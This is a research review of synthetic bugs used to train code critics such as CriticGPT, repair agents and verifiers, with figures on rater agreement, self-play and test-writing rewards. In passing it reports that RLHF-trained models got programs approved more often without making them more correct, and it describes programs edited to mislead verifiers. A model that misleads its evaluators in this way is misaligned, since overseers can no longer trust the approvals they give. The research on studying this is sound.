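The questions and answers came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept answers that were at least half Python and took the largest block of code from each. The contractors who worked on this code also rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

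In a step the researchers call tampering, a contractor edited a subtle bug into the code and described it as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor then had a model critique the altered code three times, and was supposed to try a subtler bug if all three critiques caught the first one. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice, which meant that many of the bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

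In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. The first version below is ChatGPT's and the second is the contractor's.

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For n = 3, both versions return [[], [], []], so both would pass a test that only compares return values. But the altered version repeats one list three times. Adding a 7 to the first list gives [[7], [], []] in the original and [[7], [7], [7]] in the altered version.

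The contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and also gave each an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

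### A label without a test suite

Jan Leike, who managed the team, had explained the idea a year earlier in the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). The original answer doesn't have to be perfect, because we only need to know that the edit made it worse. The method can therefore work on tasks that have no tests and no reference solution.

This is a weaker claim than the one behind Hammond and Adam-Day's dataset, which labels the untouched human program "correct". ChatGPT's answer may already contain bugs, which remain in the altered version. A critique that finds one of these but misses the contractor's bug fails the question about the inserted bug, though it can still get a good overall rating.

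The label also depends on the contractor's judgment. The specification is whatever the user typed, so the contractor decides what the user wanted and whether the edited code fails to do it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a system trained this way might learn to find things that merely seem like problems. Leike answered that a person can check the stated reason why the altered version is worse, and that this is much easier than finding the flaw. He conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term for the result.

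Contractors typically rated their own descriptions of the bugs more highly than independent raters did, although they sometimes preferred a model's critique. More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the comparisons for quality, with a median of 14% per contractor.

### Why raters need a known bug

Critiques of ordinary code are hard to compare. A critique may contain an obscure claim that the rater can't verify, or miss a serious bug that the rater misses too. Many answers have no serious bug, so they are of little use for training a critic. In any of these cases, raters may judge the critiques by their style instead.

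McAleese and colleagues had two people rate the same critiques. On ordinary low-rated answers, the raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed much more often when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description. They agreed most often on whether a critique had caught that bug.

Low agreement between raters can imply a lot of noise in their ratings. In a simple model where each rater independently picks the better critique with probability a, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so agreement falls from 82% to 58% as accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Some disagreement will be a matter of taste, but it still makes the ratings a less consistent signal for training a reward model.

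The researchers also trained critics using only unaltered answers. These critics did far worse on both inserted bugs and ChatGPT's own bugs, which the researchers attribute to the lower agreement between raters. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because GPT-4, not people, scored the critics in this comparison. If the researchers simply left out the altered answers, these critics also had less than half as much training data. The token counts in the appendix imply about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones, although McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of their training data came from tampering.

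The critics could also have found inserted bugs just by detecting where a human edit stood out from the surrounding code. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so the edits weren't obvious. Larger models did better, either because they understood the bugs or because they detected subtler traces of editing. Critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, so they can't have relied only on the cues that the classifier used.

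### Inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of bugs. One set, the detected bugs, came from tasks where an earlier rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

| | Inserted bugs | Detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the code | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Author of the bug | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| Condition for inclusion | A critic should miss it at least once in three tries | A human rater noticed it |
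| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Difficulty for human reviewers | Harder | Easier |

The difference in difficulty comes partly from how the researchers chose the bugs. Contractors were supposed to replace bugs that a critic always caught, which left the harder ones. The detected set contains only bugs that human raters had already found, so it leaves out any they missed.

This omission can make a critic look much better than it is. Suppose that ChatGPT makes 100 obvious bugs and 100 subtle ones, and that raters detect 90 of the obvious bugs and 20 of the subtle ones. Subtle bugs are then only 18% of the detected bugs, compared with half of all the bugs. A critic that catches 95% of obvious bugs and 30% of subtle ones would catch 83% of the detected bugs but only 62.5% of all the bugs.

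People can miss a large share of bugs even when they are responsible for the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that passed the available checks. The programmers were told that these checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking raters how confident they are would therefore do little to identify the bugs missing from a detected set.

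Training on human ratings may make the omission worse. The programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave evaluators ten minutes to judge each program and let them write and run their own tests. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's programs more often, but the programs were correct no more often than before. As with hidden tests, training discourages only the errors that are caught, so the bugs people detect could become less representative of the bugs that remain.

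### What CriticGPT learned to look for

Contractors also wrote critiques without help, taking a median of about 50 minutes each. On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more than the contractors, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and to the difficulty of the bugs.

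On detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%, or a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 67%. CriticGPT therefore had an advantage on ChatGPT's own mistakes, but a much smaller one than on inserted bugs. Distribution shift may not explain the whole drop, because detected bugs are also easier for people, which leaves a critic less room to outperform them.

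OpenAI's earlier paper *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) compared people evaluating summaries with and without a model's critiques, and it also found more benefit on deliberate flaws. On summaries that people had written with deliberate, subtle flaws, critiques raised the share of evaluators who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%, an increase of two thirds. On model-written summaries, evaluators with critiques found 50% more flaws. The two measures aren't quite the same, so the difference is only suggestive.

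There is more direct evidence that CriticGPT adapted to the inserted bugs. Reinforcement learning improved its performance more on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This is probably because of how critiques were rated. A comment about a type of error that contractors seldom insert is unlikely to match the known bug, and it may count against the critique as a nitpick or an invented problem.

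Training on inserted bugs still helped with natural ones. The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers also trained a version of ChatGPT with about as much training as CriticGPT. On detected bugs, CriticGPT found more problems and made fewer false claims than this version.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to production ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time on detected bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT could be less thorough than production ChatGPT on these bugs.

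To make the critiques more thorough, the researchers added a search step. It repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage of the code and comment on it, producing 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The main results use a setting that gives an average of four quoted passages per critique. Search improved CriticGPT's results on both sets of bugs, so it could evidently still produce some of the criticism it had learned to leave out.

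Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments. Their finished critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. Raters preferred them to critiques by unaided contractors 60.4% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues state that the inserted bugs are "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors", and suggest training models to insert bugs instead. Leike had called model-made flaws "a more honest distribution" in the interview. The inserted bugs are also simpler than many real bugs, because a contractor has to be able to describe each one as a single problem. The code samples CriticGPT reviewed were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines or files.

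### Answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to check human labels in ChatGPT's training data, running it on a large number of answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

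Most of these answers were not code, so the figures are not error rates for code labels. The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it does not mean that a quarter of all "flawless" labels were wrong. Suppose CriticGPT flagged 200 of 1,000 answers. Reviewing those 200 would lead to 48 lower ratings, while an unaided second review of all 1,000 would lead to 60. In this example, reviewing only the flagged answers produces 80% as many lower ratings with a fifth of the reviews.

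The comparison also mixes two effects, because CriticGPT chose which answers people would look at again and its critiques pointed them to possible problems. A critique could have helped reviewers see a real problem or led them to accept a false one, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading invented problems. Having people review the same flagged answers without the critiques would separate the two effects. Three quarters of the flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so using the flags themselves as labels would have introduced many errors.

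### Errors found by tests

In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues took the labels from test suites instead of people. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and showing them a model's critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve it.

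These bugs occurred naturally and did not have to be noticed first, so the result is a reason not to rely on the detected set alone. But it came from an early critic that wrote one critique per solution and did not use the search step. The solutions were also unusual, because the problems were so hard that the researchers needed many samples to find correct solutions. They suspect that a single critique was not enough to counter the large amount of computing used for sampling.

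*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested much newer models on natural errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python tasks, and Dong collected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed each solution eight times. A single review caught 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. When a flag from any of the eight reviews counted, the model caught 30%, but it also flagged 16% of a sample of correct programs.

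Some of the missed errors may be labelling mistakes. Reviewers from three groups of models all missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs. For 44 of these 57, two models later agreed that the task description did not make clear what output the hidden tests should require. CriticGPT's contractors could also misjudge what a user wanted, but each had to write down what was wrong with the code, so others could check the explanation. A failed hidden test does not provide one.

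## Bugs written by models to train repair agents

OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs by hand into about 7,300 of ChatGPT's answers. Training an agent to repair software requires many more bugs, and each must be in a project that runs and has tests that fail until the bug is fixed.

Real bugs for training repair agents are hard to collect. *SWE-Next* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of fixes in real projects give a task that tests can check. Getting old versions of a project to run is also expensive. *Change2Task* (2026) cites one collection of 45,320 environments that cost about $891,000, or roughly $20 each.

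Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, avoided most of this cost by setting up one recent version of each project and then creating hundreds of bugs in it. They made 50,137 tasks in 128 Python projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one author's work. That price includes written bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks.

Real bugs have since become less scarce. *SWE-Universe* (2026) started from 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks. Developers still use artificial bugs alongside real ones, as the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes for a released coding model.

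### Rules, requests and accidents

The oldest way to create bugs is to change code by rule, as He and colleagues did when they swapped variables and operators. A developer can also ask a model to break working code, or give it an ordinary programming task and keep the result if it happens to fail a test. Yang and colleagues tried all three methods. To get accidental bugs, they gave a model only a function's header and description and had it write the function again. They also had a model undo a real pull request.

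They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs of each kind of bug.

| How the bug was made | Attempts that broke a test | Median lines edited | SWE-bench Verified score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rule | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| Model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| Model asked to rewrite a function | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| Model asked to undo a pull request | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

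The scores have margins of error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the bugs made on request clearly did worse. Accidental bugs were no better than random rule-based changes. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) also got their weakest results from simply asking a model for bugs. The model tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0.

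In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) used only bugs that a model had written by accident. They removed the body of a function or class from a working project, had Qwen 2.5 Coder write it again, and kept the versions that failed at least one test. This left 9,459 of the 21,804 versions.

One of their examples comes from pydantic, a library that checks data. The original code turns bytes into text with Python's `encodebytes`, while the model used `b64encode`. The two functions differ in where they add line breaks:

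```
base64.encodebytes(b"hi")   # b'aGk=\n'
base64.b64encode(b"hi")     # b'aGk='
```

One of pydantic's tests failed because of this difference, so the model's version counts as a bug. Yet pydantic's developers switched to `b64encode` in version 2.10. The failed test shows that the behaviour changed, which matters to anyone relying on the old output, but it can't show that the new behaviour is a mistake.

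Pham and colleagues compared their bugs with the real ones in SWE-Gym. A model trained on all of their data solved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, compared with 13% for one trained on SWE-Gym, but their dataset had almost four times as many bugs. With 1,000 successful repairs from each source, the scores were 11.7% for synthetic bugs and 11.3% for real ones. On BugsInPy, another set of real Python bugs, training on real bugs gave the higher score, 19.6% against 17.7%. The advantage of synthetic bugs here is that it is easy to make more of them.

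Eleven people with Python experience also tried to tell synthetic bugs from real ones, and 55% of their 377 answers were right. They mistook 101 of 184 synthetic bugs for real ones and 68 of 193 real bugs for synthetic ones. The bugs may be easier to tell apart than this suggests, because participants also read a short description of each bug by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have made the two kinds sound more alike.

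### Breaking a project by adding a feature

Rewriting a function puts the mistake in one place, but in real development a change in one file often breaks something in another. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this by asking a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to think of a new feature for a project and add it. The feature had to involve related changes in at least two files and leave existing behaviour intact. If an existing test broke anyway, they kept the result as a bug and had a model write a bug report from the test output. According to their overview of the method, the agent also keeps changing the code until a test fails, which would make some of these bugs less accidental than others.

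For comparison, they asked the same agent to plant subtle bugs. They then had a model sort the bugs from all their sources into ten types. The feature bugs were spread fairly evenly across the types, much like those in SWE-bench and in R2E-Gym, a dataset made by reversing human changes. A large share of SWE-smith's bugs were faulty conditions. Most of the planted bugs involved stale or shared data, or code that altered its own inputs. But the instructions for planting bugs had suggested these kinds, so the narrow range may come as much from the prompt as from the agent's intent to create bugs.

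The feature bugs were the least like the human examples in size. The last column gives the score of a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. Sonwane and colleagues first trained the model on 5,621 successful repairs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, after which it scored 49.9%. They then trained it on about 1,200 more repairs from a single source.

| Source of the bugs | Files changed | Net lines changed | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Score after extra training |
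|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.2 | 5.6 | 70.8% | used as the test |
| R2E-Gym | 2.6 | 36.0 | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | −3.2 | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| Deliberate bugs | 1.3 | 12.4 | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Feature bugs | 4.2 | 415.9 | 41.4% | 51.9% |

The sizes are not quite comparable. A feature bug's size includes the whole feature, with about half of its lines being documentation, whereas a SWE-bench bug's size includes only the developer's later fix. The human change that introduced the SWE-bench bug may also have been a large feature.

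According to the abstract of *BugPilot*, training on its dataset gave results 2% better than training on other bug datasets, with 1,200 bugs instead of 3,000. That gain is 2 points over the first stage of training alone. Compared with adding the same amount of data from R2E-Gym or SWE-smith, the gain was 1.2 or 1.4 points, which is six or seven tasks out of 500. Adding the feature bugs to the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model lowered its score from 41.1% to 40.4%, but reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%.

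Their best model, FrogBoss, was trained on repairs from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the feature bugs. Its score of 54.6% was a record for a 32-billion-parameter model in October 2025. A year later, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better on most of the same tasks without extra training, according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*.

The feature bugs were also the hardest to repair, which might explain their small advantage. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the deliberate bugs were harder than those in SWE-smith and added nothing. But deliberate bugs can be useful if they vary enough. For *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent damage machine-learning projects and told it how many files and lines to change, so the bugs weren't all one-line edits. An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible. Training Qwen3.5-9B on repairs at all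 levels of difficulty raised its score on SWE-bench Lite from 24.3% to 33.0%, while training on only the easy ones lowered it to 17.0%.

### When the broken test is the problem

A feature can break a test without being wrong. *BugPilot*'s appendix gives nine examples of feature bugs, and at least two look like sound changes. In one, the agent added a category of made-up technology data to Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses. This broke an existing test that compares Faker's categories with a fixed list, and the bug report describes the extra category as the problem. In the other, a change to the code-colouring library pygments made some text easier to read. The failing test's message begins "congrats, you improved a contrast!" and includes a request to update the stored values.

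Both cases are false negatives, and an agent trained to make these tests pass would learn to remove a harmless feature or undo an improvement. The examples were chosen to illustrate types of bug, so they don't show how common such cases are.

Sound features mislabelled as bugs will probably become more common as the agents improve. Suppose that tests fail for 80% of features that break something and for 5% of sound features. If 400 of an agent's 1,000 features break something, the tests flag 320 real bugs and 30 sound features, so 91% of the collected bugs are real. If a better agent breaks something in only 20 of 1,000, the tests flag 16 real bugs and 49 sound features, so only 25% are real. Sonwane and colleagues also warn that a strong model may stop making bugs, and suggest using the weaker model that is being trained to make them instead.

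### One model makes the bugs and fixes them

In self-play, the model being trained also supplies its own bugs. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder alternate between two roles. As the generator, it receives a task with a correct solution and edits the solution so that the program still runs but fails a test. As the fixer, it sees the task, the buggy program and the test output, and makes four separate attempts at a repair. The fixer earns 1 for each program that passes every test and 0 otherwise. If ρ is the share of the four repairs that pass, the generator earns

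- 1 if ρ is between 0.25 and 0.75,
- −0.2 if ρ is 0 or 1,
- −1 if the program doesn't run or doesn't fail a test.

With four attempts per bug, the generator therefore earns a reward of 1 whenever the fixer succeeds on some attempts but not all. These are also the only bugs the fixer can learn from under GRPO. As the fixer improves, the generator has to write harder bugs.

These rewards do not favour bugs that someone would make by accident. A generator could earn full reward by making a sorting function reverse its output for lists of exactly seven items. A test that uses such a list shows that the bug exists, but not whether it is realistic.

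Choi and colleagues saw the effect of this in training. The fixer kept getting better at repairing the generator's bugs. On bugs from other sources it improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had made or edited. Using separate models for the two roles did not prevent this "distribution drift", as they call it. Limiting the generator to a fixed set of code changes did not prevent it either, and left the fixer worse than the untrained model on three of the four kinds of bug tested.

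Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses 900 reference bugs in two ways. During training, a reference bug sometimes replaces the generator's bug, so the fixer keeps practising on outside examples. The generator also gets a bonus for edits that resemble the reference bugs. To calculate it, an embedding model turns each edit into a list of numbers, so that similar edits get similar lists. The generator's reward for a valid bug b becomes

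r(b) + 0.2 × clip(s(b) − B),

where r(b) is the reward above, s(b) is the edit's average similarity to its five nearest reference bugs, B is a running average of recent similarities, and clip limits the size of the bonus. Subtracting B means that a bug earns a bonus only if it is more like the reference bugs than the generator's recent output.

### Four kinds of bug for the same tasks

To test the fixers, Choi and colleagues used four buggy programs for each of 127 Python tasks. For the "human" version, annotators put one to four small errors into a correct solution, so these too are inserted bugs. For the "edited" version, annotators changed an incorrect program written by GPT-5-mini but left it incorrect. The other two are failed attempts, one by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and one by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The reference bugs came from the same four sources but different tasks. The table shows the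 share of bugs repaired at the first attempt.

| Bugs | No training | Fixer only | Self-play | Anchored, all four sources | Anchored, human bugs only | Anchored, model bugs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| Edited | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Qwen | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% | 11.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% | 11.0% | 17.3% |
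| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 32.0% | 34.5% |

(The averages in the last two columns are recalculated from the four scores, because the paper appears to have swapped them.)

Anchoring raised the average score for self-play by 7.0 points, a relative gain of 24%. Most of the gain came from model-written bugs. On human-written bugs it was 1.3 points, or fewer than two tasks. Ordinary self-play still beats the untrained model on human-written bugs in this comparison because the researchers chose which version of each model to test by its results on separate tasks, so they could pick one from before the worst of the drift. In another comparison in the paper, ordinary self-play repaired only 31.7% of the human-written bugs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

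The reference bugs alone do not account for the gain. The "fixer only" model trained on the same reference bugs, plus bugs from a generator that never changed, and averaged 27.9%. Adding only the reference bugs to self-play gave 29.5%, and adding only the similarity bonus gave 30.9%. On DebugBench, an outside set of Python bugs, anchoring raised the score only from 58.7% to 60.3%, so part of the larger gain probably depends on having reference bugs from the same sources as the test.

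The untrained model repaired 58.3% of the human bugs but only 7.1% of the Qwen bugs, which are its own natural mistakes. A human bug is a few small edits away from a correct solution, while a failed attempt by the model may be wrong throughout. A model that misunderstood a task once may also misunderstand it again.

The tests may contribute too. GPT-5.2 repaired 19.7% of the Qwen bugs without the test output and 44.9% with it, but it repaired 67.7% of the human bugs either way. The output can help a model locate an error, but it can also reveal a requirement the task doesn't state. The human bugs start from a solution that already meets any such requirement. Some of the "incorrect" Qwen programs may therefore be reasonable answers to an incomplete description.

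### Self-play on whole projects

Wei and colleagues had more success with self-play on whole projects. Their 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written issues and tests in the same projects. Both benchmarks use real bugs, so the model evidently did not drift as Choi and colleagues describe, at least during the reported training. One likely reason is that its best bugs stayed close to human code. It made them either by deleting large pieces of a project, which the fixer had to rebuild, or by undoing changes from the project's history.

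*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran this method with a different model and found a smaller gain, from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro. In a preliminary test, the model's four repair attempts per bug all failed on 47 of 63 generated bugs and all succeeded on 3, so GRPO could learn from only the other 13. Liang and colleagues added a stronger model's successful repairs of some bugs that their own model could not fix, and used its results to choose further training tasks. This raised the score to 31.7%.

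### Whose bugs should the training set imitate?

In most of these studies, "realistic" means similar to human bugs. Pham and colleagues asked whether people could tell their bugs from those on GitHub, and Sonwane and colleagues compared theirs with human changes. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) goes further and trains a model to imitate human mistakes, using pairs of rejected and accepted programs that are at least 70% alike. Researchers usually compare the results on SWE-bench Verified, which also consists of bugs in human-written code.

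This is a sensible target for an agent that will maintain old, human-written projects, but less so for one that will mostly repair code written by itself or other agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that made a faulty change usually submits the fix as well. A higher score on SWE-bench Verified would not show that an agent had become better at repairing agent-written code.

Choi and colleagues' results show that the choice of target matters. With only human bugs as references, the fixer did best on human bugs but repaired fewer gpt-oss bugs than it did after ordinary self-play. Using model bugs as references gave better results on both kinds of model-written code, and using all four sources improved those results further, perhaps because the pool was more varied.

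Which model wrote the bugs may also matter. Choi and colleagues found that bugs by the same author tend to resemble each other. Qwen's were more often type errors and misused library functions, while the stronger gpt-oss more often missed unusual cases. A dataset of one model's mistakes may therefore suit its successor poorly. Self-play has an advantage here because the bugs change with the model, but the bugs a model inserts on purpose are not necessarily the ones it makes when trying to write correct code.

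Wei and colleagues partly avoid this by reusing the fixer's failed repairs as new bugs. These bugs are on-policy data because the current model made them while trying to write correct code. But they come from repairing code, and a model may make different mistakes when it writes a new feature.

Choi and colleagues came closest to a test on a future model's code when they used their small fixers to repair programs by two larger models that had supplied no reference bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-33B solved 29.5% of the tasks by itself. After two rounds of repair, the share was 36.2% with the untrained fixer, 37.8% with the self-play fixer and 43.3% with the anchored one. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's programs, the share reached 44.9% with the anchored fixer. It was the same when DeepSeek-Coder-33B did the repairs, although that model is almost five times as large as the fixer and had no special training in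 repair.

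## Verifiers tested on errors from new sources

Choi and colleagues tested their fixer on programs from two models that had supplied none of its reference bugs. Other researchers have run similar tests on verifiers, training them on one source of code or errors and testing them on another. If a verifier does worse on the new source, it may have learned signs of error that are missing there, or the new errors may be harder for any verifier to detect.

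### Rewarding a test for what it rejects

A test that a coding agent writes for its own patch may reflect the same misunderstanding of the issue as the patch. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-30B to write tests that reject wrong patches. They used 230 SWE-bench Verified tasks for training and the other 270 for testing.

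For each training task, the agent makes six attempts, each consisting of a patch and a test with several assertions. The training system then makes eight variants of each patch. Some come from fixed rules, such as changing a boundary value, and others from Claude Opus 4.8. A variant, or any of the agent's other five patches, counts as wrong if it fails the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent's test gets credit for detecting a wrong patch only if an assertion fails, not if the run crashes.

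If S is the set of wrong patches and K is the set that the test detects, the reward for the test is

v = |K|/|S| + 0.5 (if it detects all of S) − 0.5 (if it accepts the agent's own patch and that patch is wrong) − 0.25 (if it rejects the agent's own patch and that patch is correct).

A test that detects eight of ten wrong patches scores 0.8, or 0.3 if it also accepts the agent's own wrong patch. A correct patch adds 3 points, so every correct patch ranks above every wrong one.

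The agent also gets a bonus for individual assertions. Each detected variant adds a fixed amount of credit, which is split among the assertions that detect it, so an assertion gets the most credit for a variant that no other assertion detects. In the paper's worked example, a program wrongly rejects a legal separator character. A test that only retries the separator detects at most one of the eight variants. The test also has to check specific outputs for other inputs to detect the rest.

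The agent's median test had no assertions before this training and 11 afterwards. The share of held-out tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%. Training that rewarded only correct patches raised it to 39.6%.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Mohsin and colleagues then evaluated the agent's tests on a fixed collection of patches for the held-out tasks. The first three columns of figures show the share of wrong patches rejected by the original model, by the model after supervised training on recorded repair attempts, and by the model after reinforcement learning. The last column shows the share of correct patches the model accepted after reinforcement learning.

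| Source of the wrong patches | Original | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of planted error | 72% | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| New kinds of planted error | 64% | 73% | 84% | 78% |
| Variants by a model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| Natural wrong patches by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% | 78% |

After reinforcement learning, the rejection rate falls by 17 points from the first row to the last. It falls by 21 points for the original model, which had not been trained on any of these planted errors, so natural errors are probably harder to detect, whatever a verifier has trained on. Mohsin and colleagues instead attribute the decline after training to distribution shift rather than difficulty, because the tasks are the same in every row.

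Reinforcement learning's lead over supervised training stays at 11 to 12 points in every row, which suggests that the new skill carries over to natural errors. But it cut the share of missed errors by more than half on familiar errors, from 20% to 9%, and by only about a third on natural errors, from 38% to 26%. By this measure, part of the benefit was specific to the kinds of error used in training.

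A patch counts as wrong here if it fails the benchmark's hidden tests, which sometimes reject valid fixes. Some of the 26% may therefore be good patches that the agent's test correctly accepted. This probably affects natural patches most. If a variant of a working patch fails, the planted change is the likely cause, but a natural patch may fail only because its author chose a name or message the tests don't expect. The choice of systems also seems to matter, since the same verifier rejected 87.4% of the wrong patches in another set, which came from several models.

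Only 41.7% of the patches that the trained agent's tests accepted were correct, mainly because correct patches were rare. The tests accepted 80% of correct patches and 12.6% of wrong ones, so about one patch in ten was correct, assuming all three figures describe the same patches.

The agent's tests caught many more new errors when Claude wrote some of the planted errors used in training. With variants made only by fixed rules, the agent learned to write tests that caught every variant on every training task, but only 66% of new variants on held-out tasks. When Claude also wrote variants, the tests caught every variant on only 88% of training tasks, but caught 85% of the new ones. Perfect scores on easy training errors were evidently a poor predictor of how well the tests would do elsewhere.

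Even a test that catches every variant in a sample may miss others. If each variant has a probability ρ of escaping, the chance that a test catches M independent variants is (1 − ρ)^M. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit

ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/M),

which is 8.9% for 32 variants. The limit applies only to variants drawn in the same way, so it doesn't cover the mistakes of a different model.

Mohsin and colleagues also paired the original and trained patch writers with both the original and trained verifiers. Replacing the original verifier with the trained one raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 percentage points with the original patch writer and by 4.5 points with the trained patch writer. There is no sign that training the patch writer made the verifier less useful, though the margin of error on the difference between these gains is about 2.5 points either way.

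### Stronger authors and subtler errors

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tests several kinds of shift separately. Weaker and stronger language models wrote solutions to 4,903 contest problems. For each problem, the verifier receives two to five solutions, exactly one of which passes every test, and has to pick that one. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time.

The weaker models wrote all the training programs, and the incorrect programs failed at least half of their tests. The table shows how often verifiers of three sizes, given in billions of parameters, picked the correct program after the full training.

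| Test programs | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| Written by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Edited to mislead the verifier | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier scored 4 points lower when the code came from stronger authors and 21 points lower when the errors were subtler. The misleading edits made wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse.

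The verifier did only slightly worse with stronger authors, partly because of the test's design. The wrong programs in that test still failed at least half of their tests, so subtler mistakes were left out. Iyengar found that a strong model's wrong programs pass simple tests more often, so as a policy improves, the verifier will probably face both a stronger author and subtler errors. The verifier's training does not explain the whole 21-point drop, because subtler errors would be harder for any verifier. Training another verifier on those errors would show how much of the drop it could recover.

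### When on-policy training mattered

*Aletheia* also compares on-policy and off-policy training, but there the terms refer to the verifier's own output. The verifier writes out its reasoning before it picks a program. In on-policy training with GRPO, it learns from verdicts that its current version has just produced. In off-policy training with DPO (direct preference optimisation), it learns from a fixed collection of good and bad verdicts. The programs being judged did not come from a policy in training in either case.

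Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time. These are average accuracies over the four test sets.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Fixed verdicts instead of on-policy ones | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
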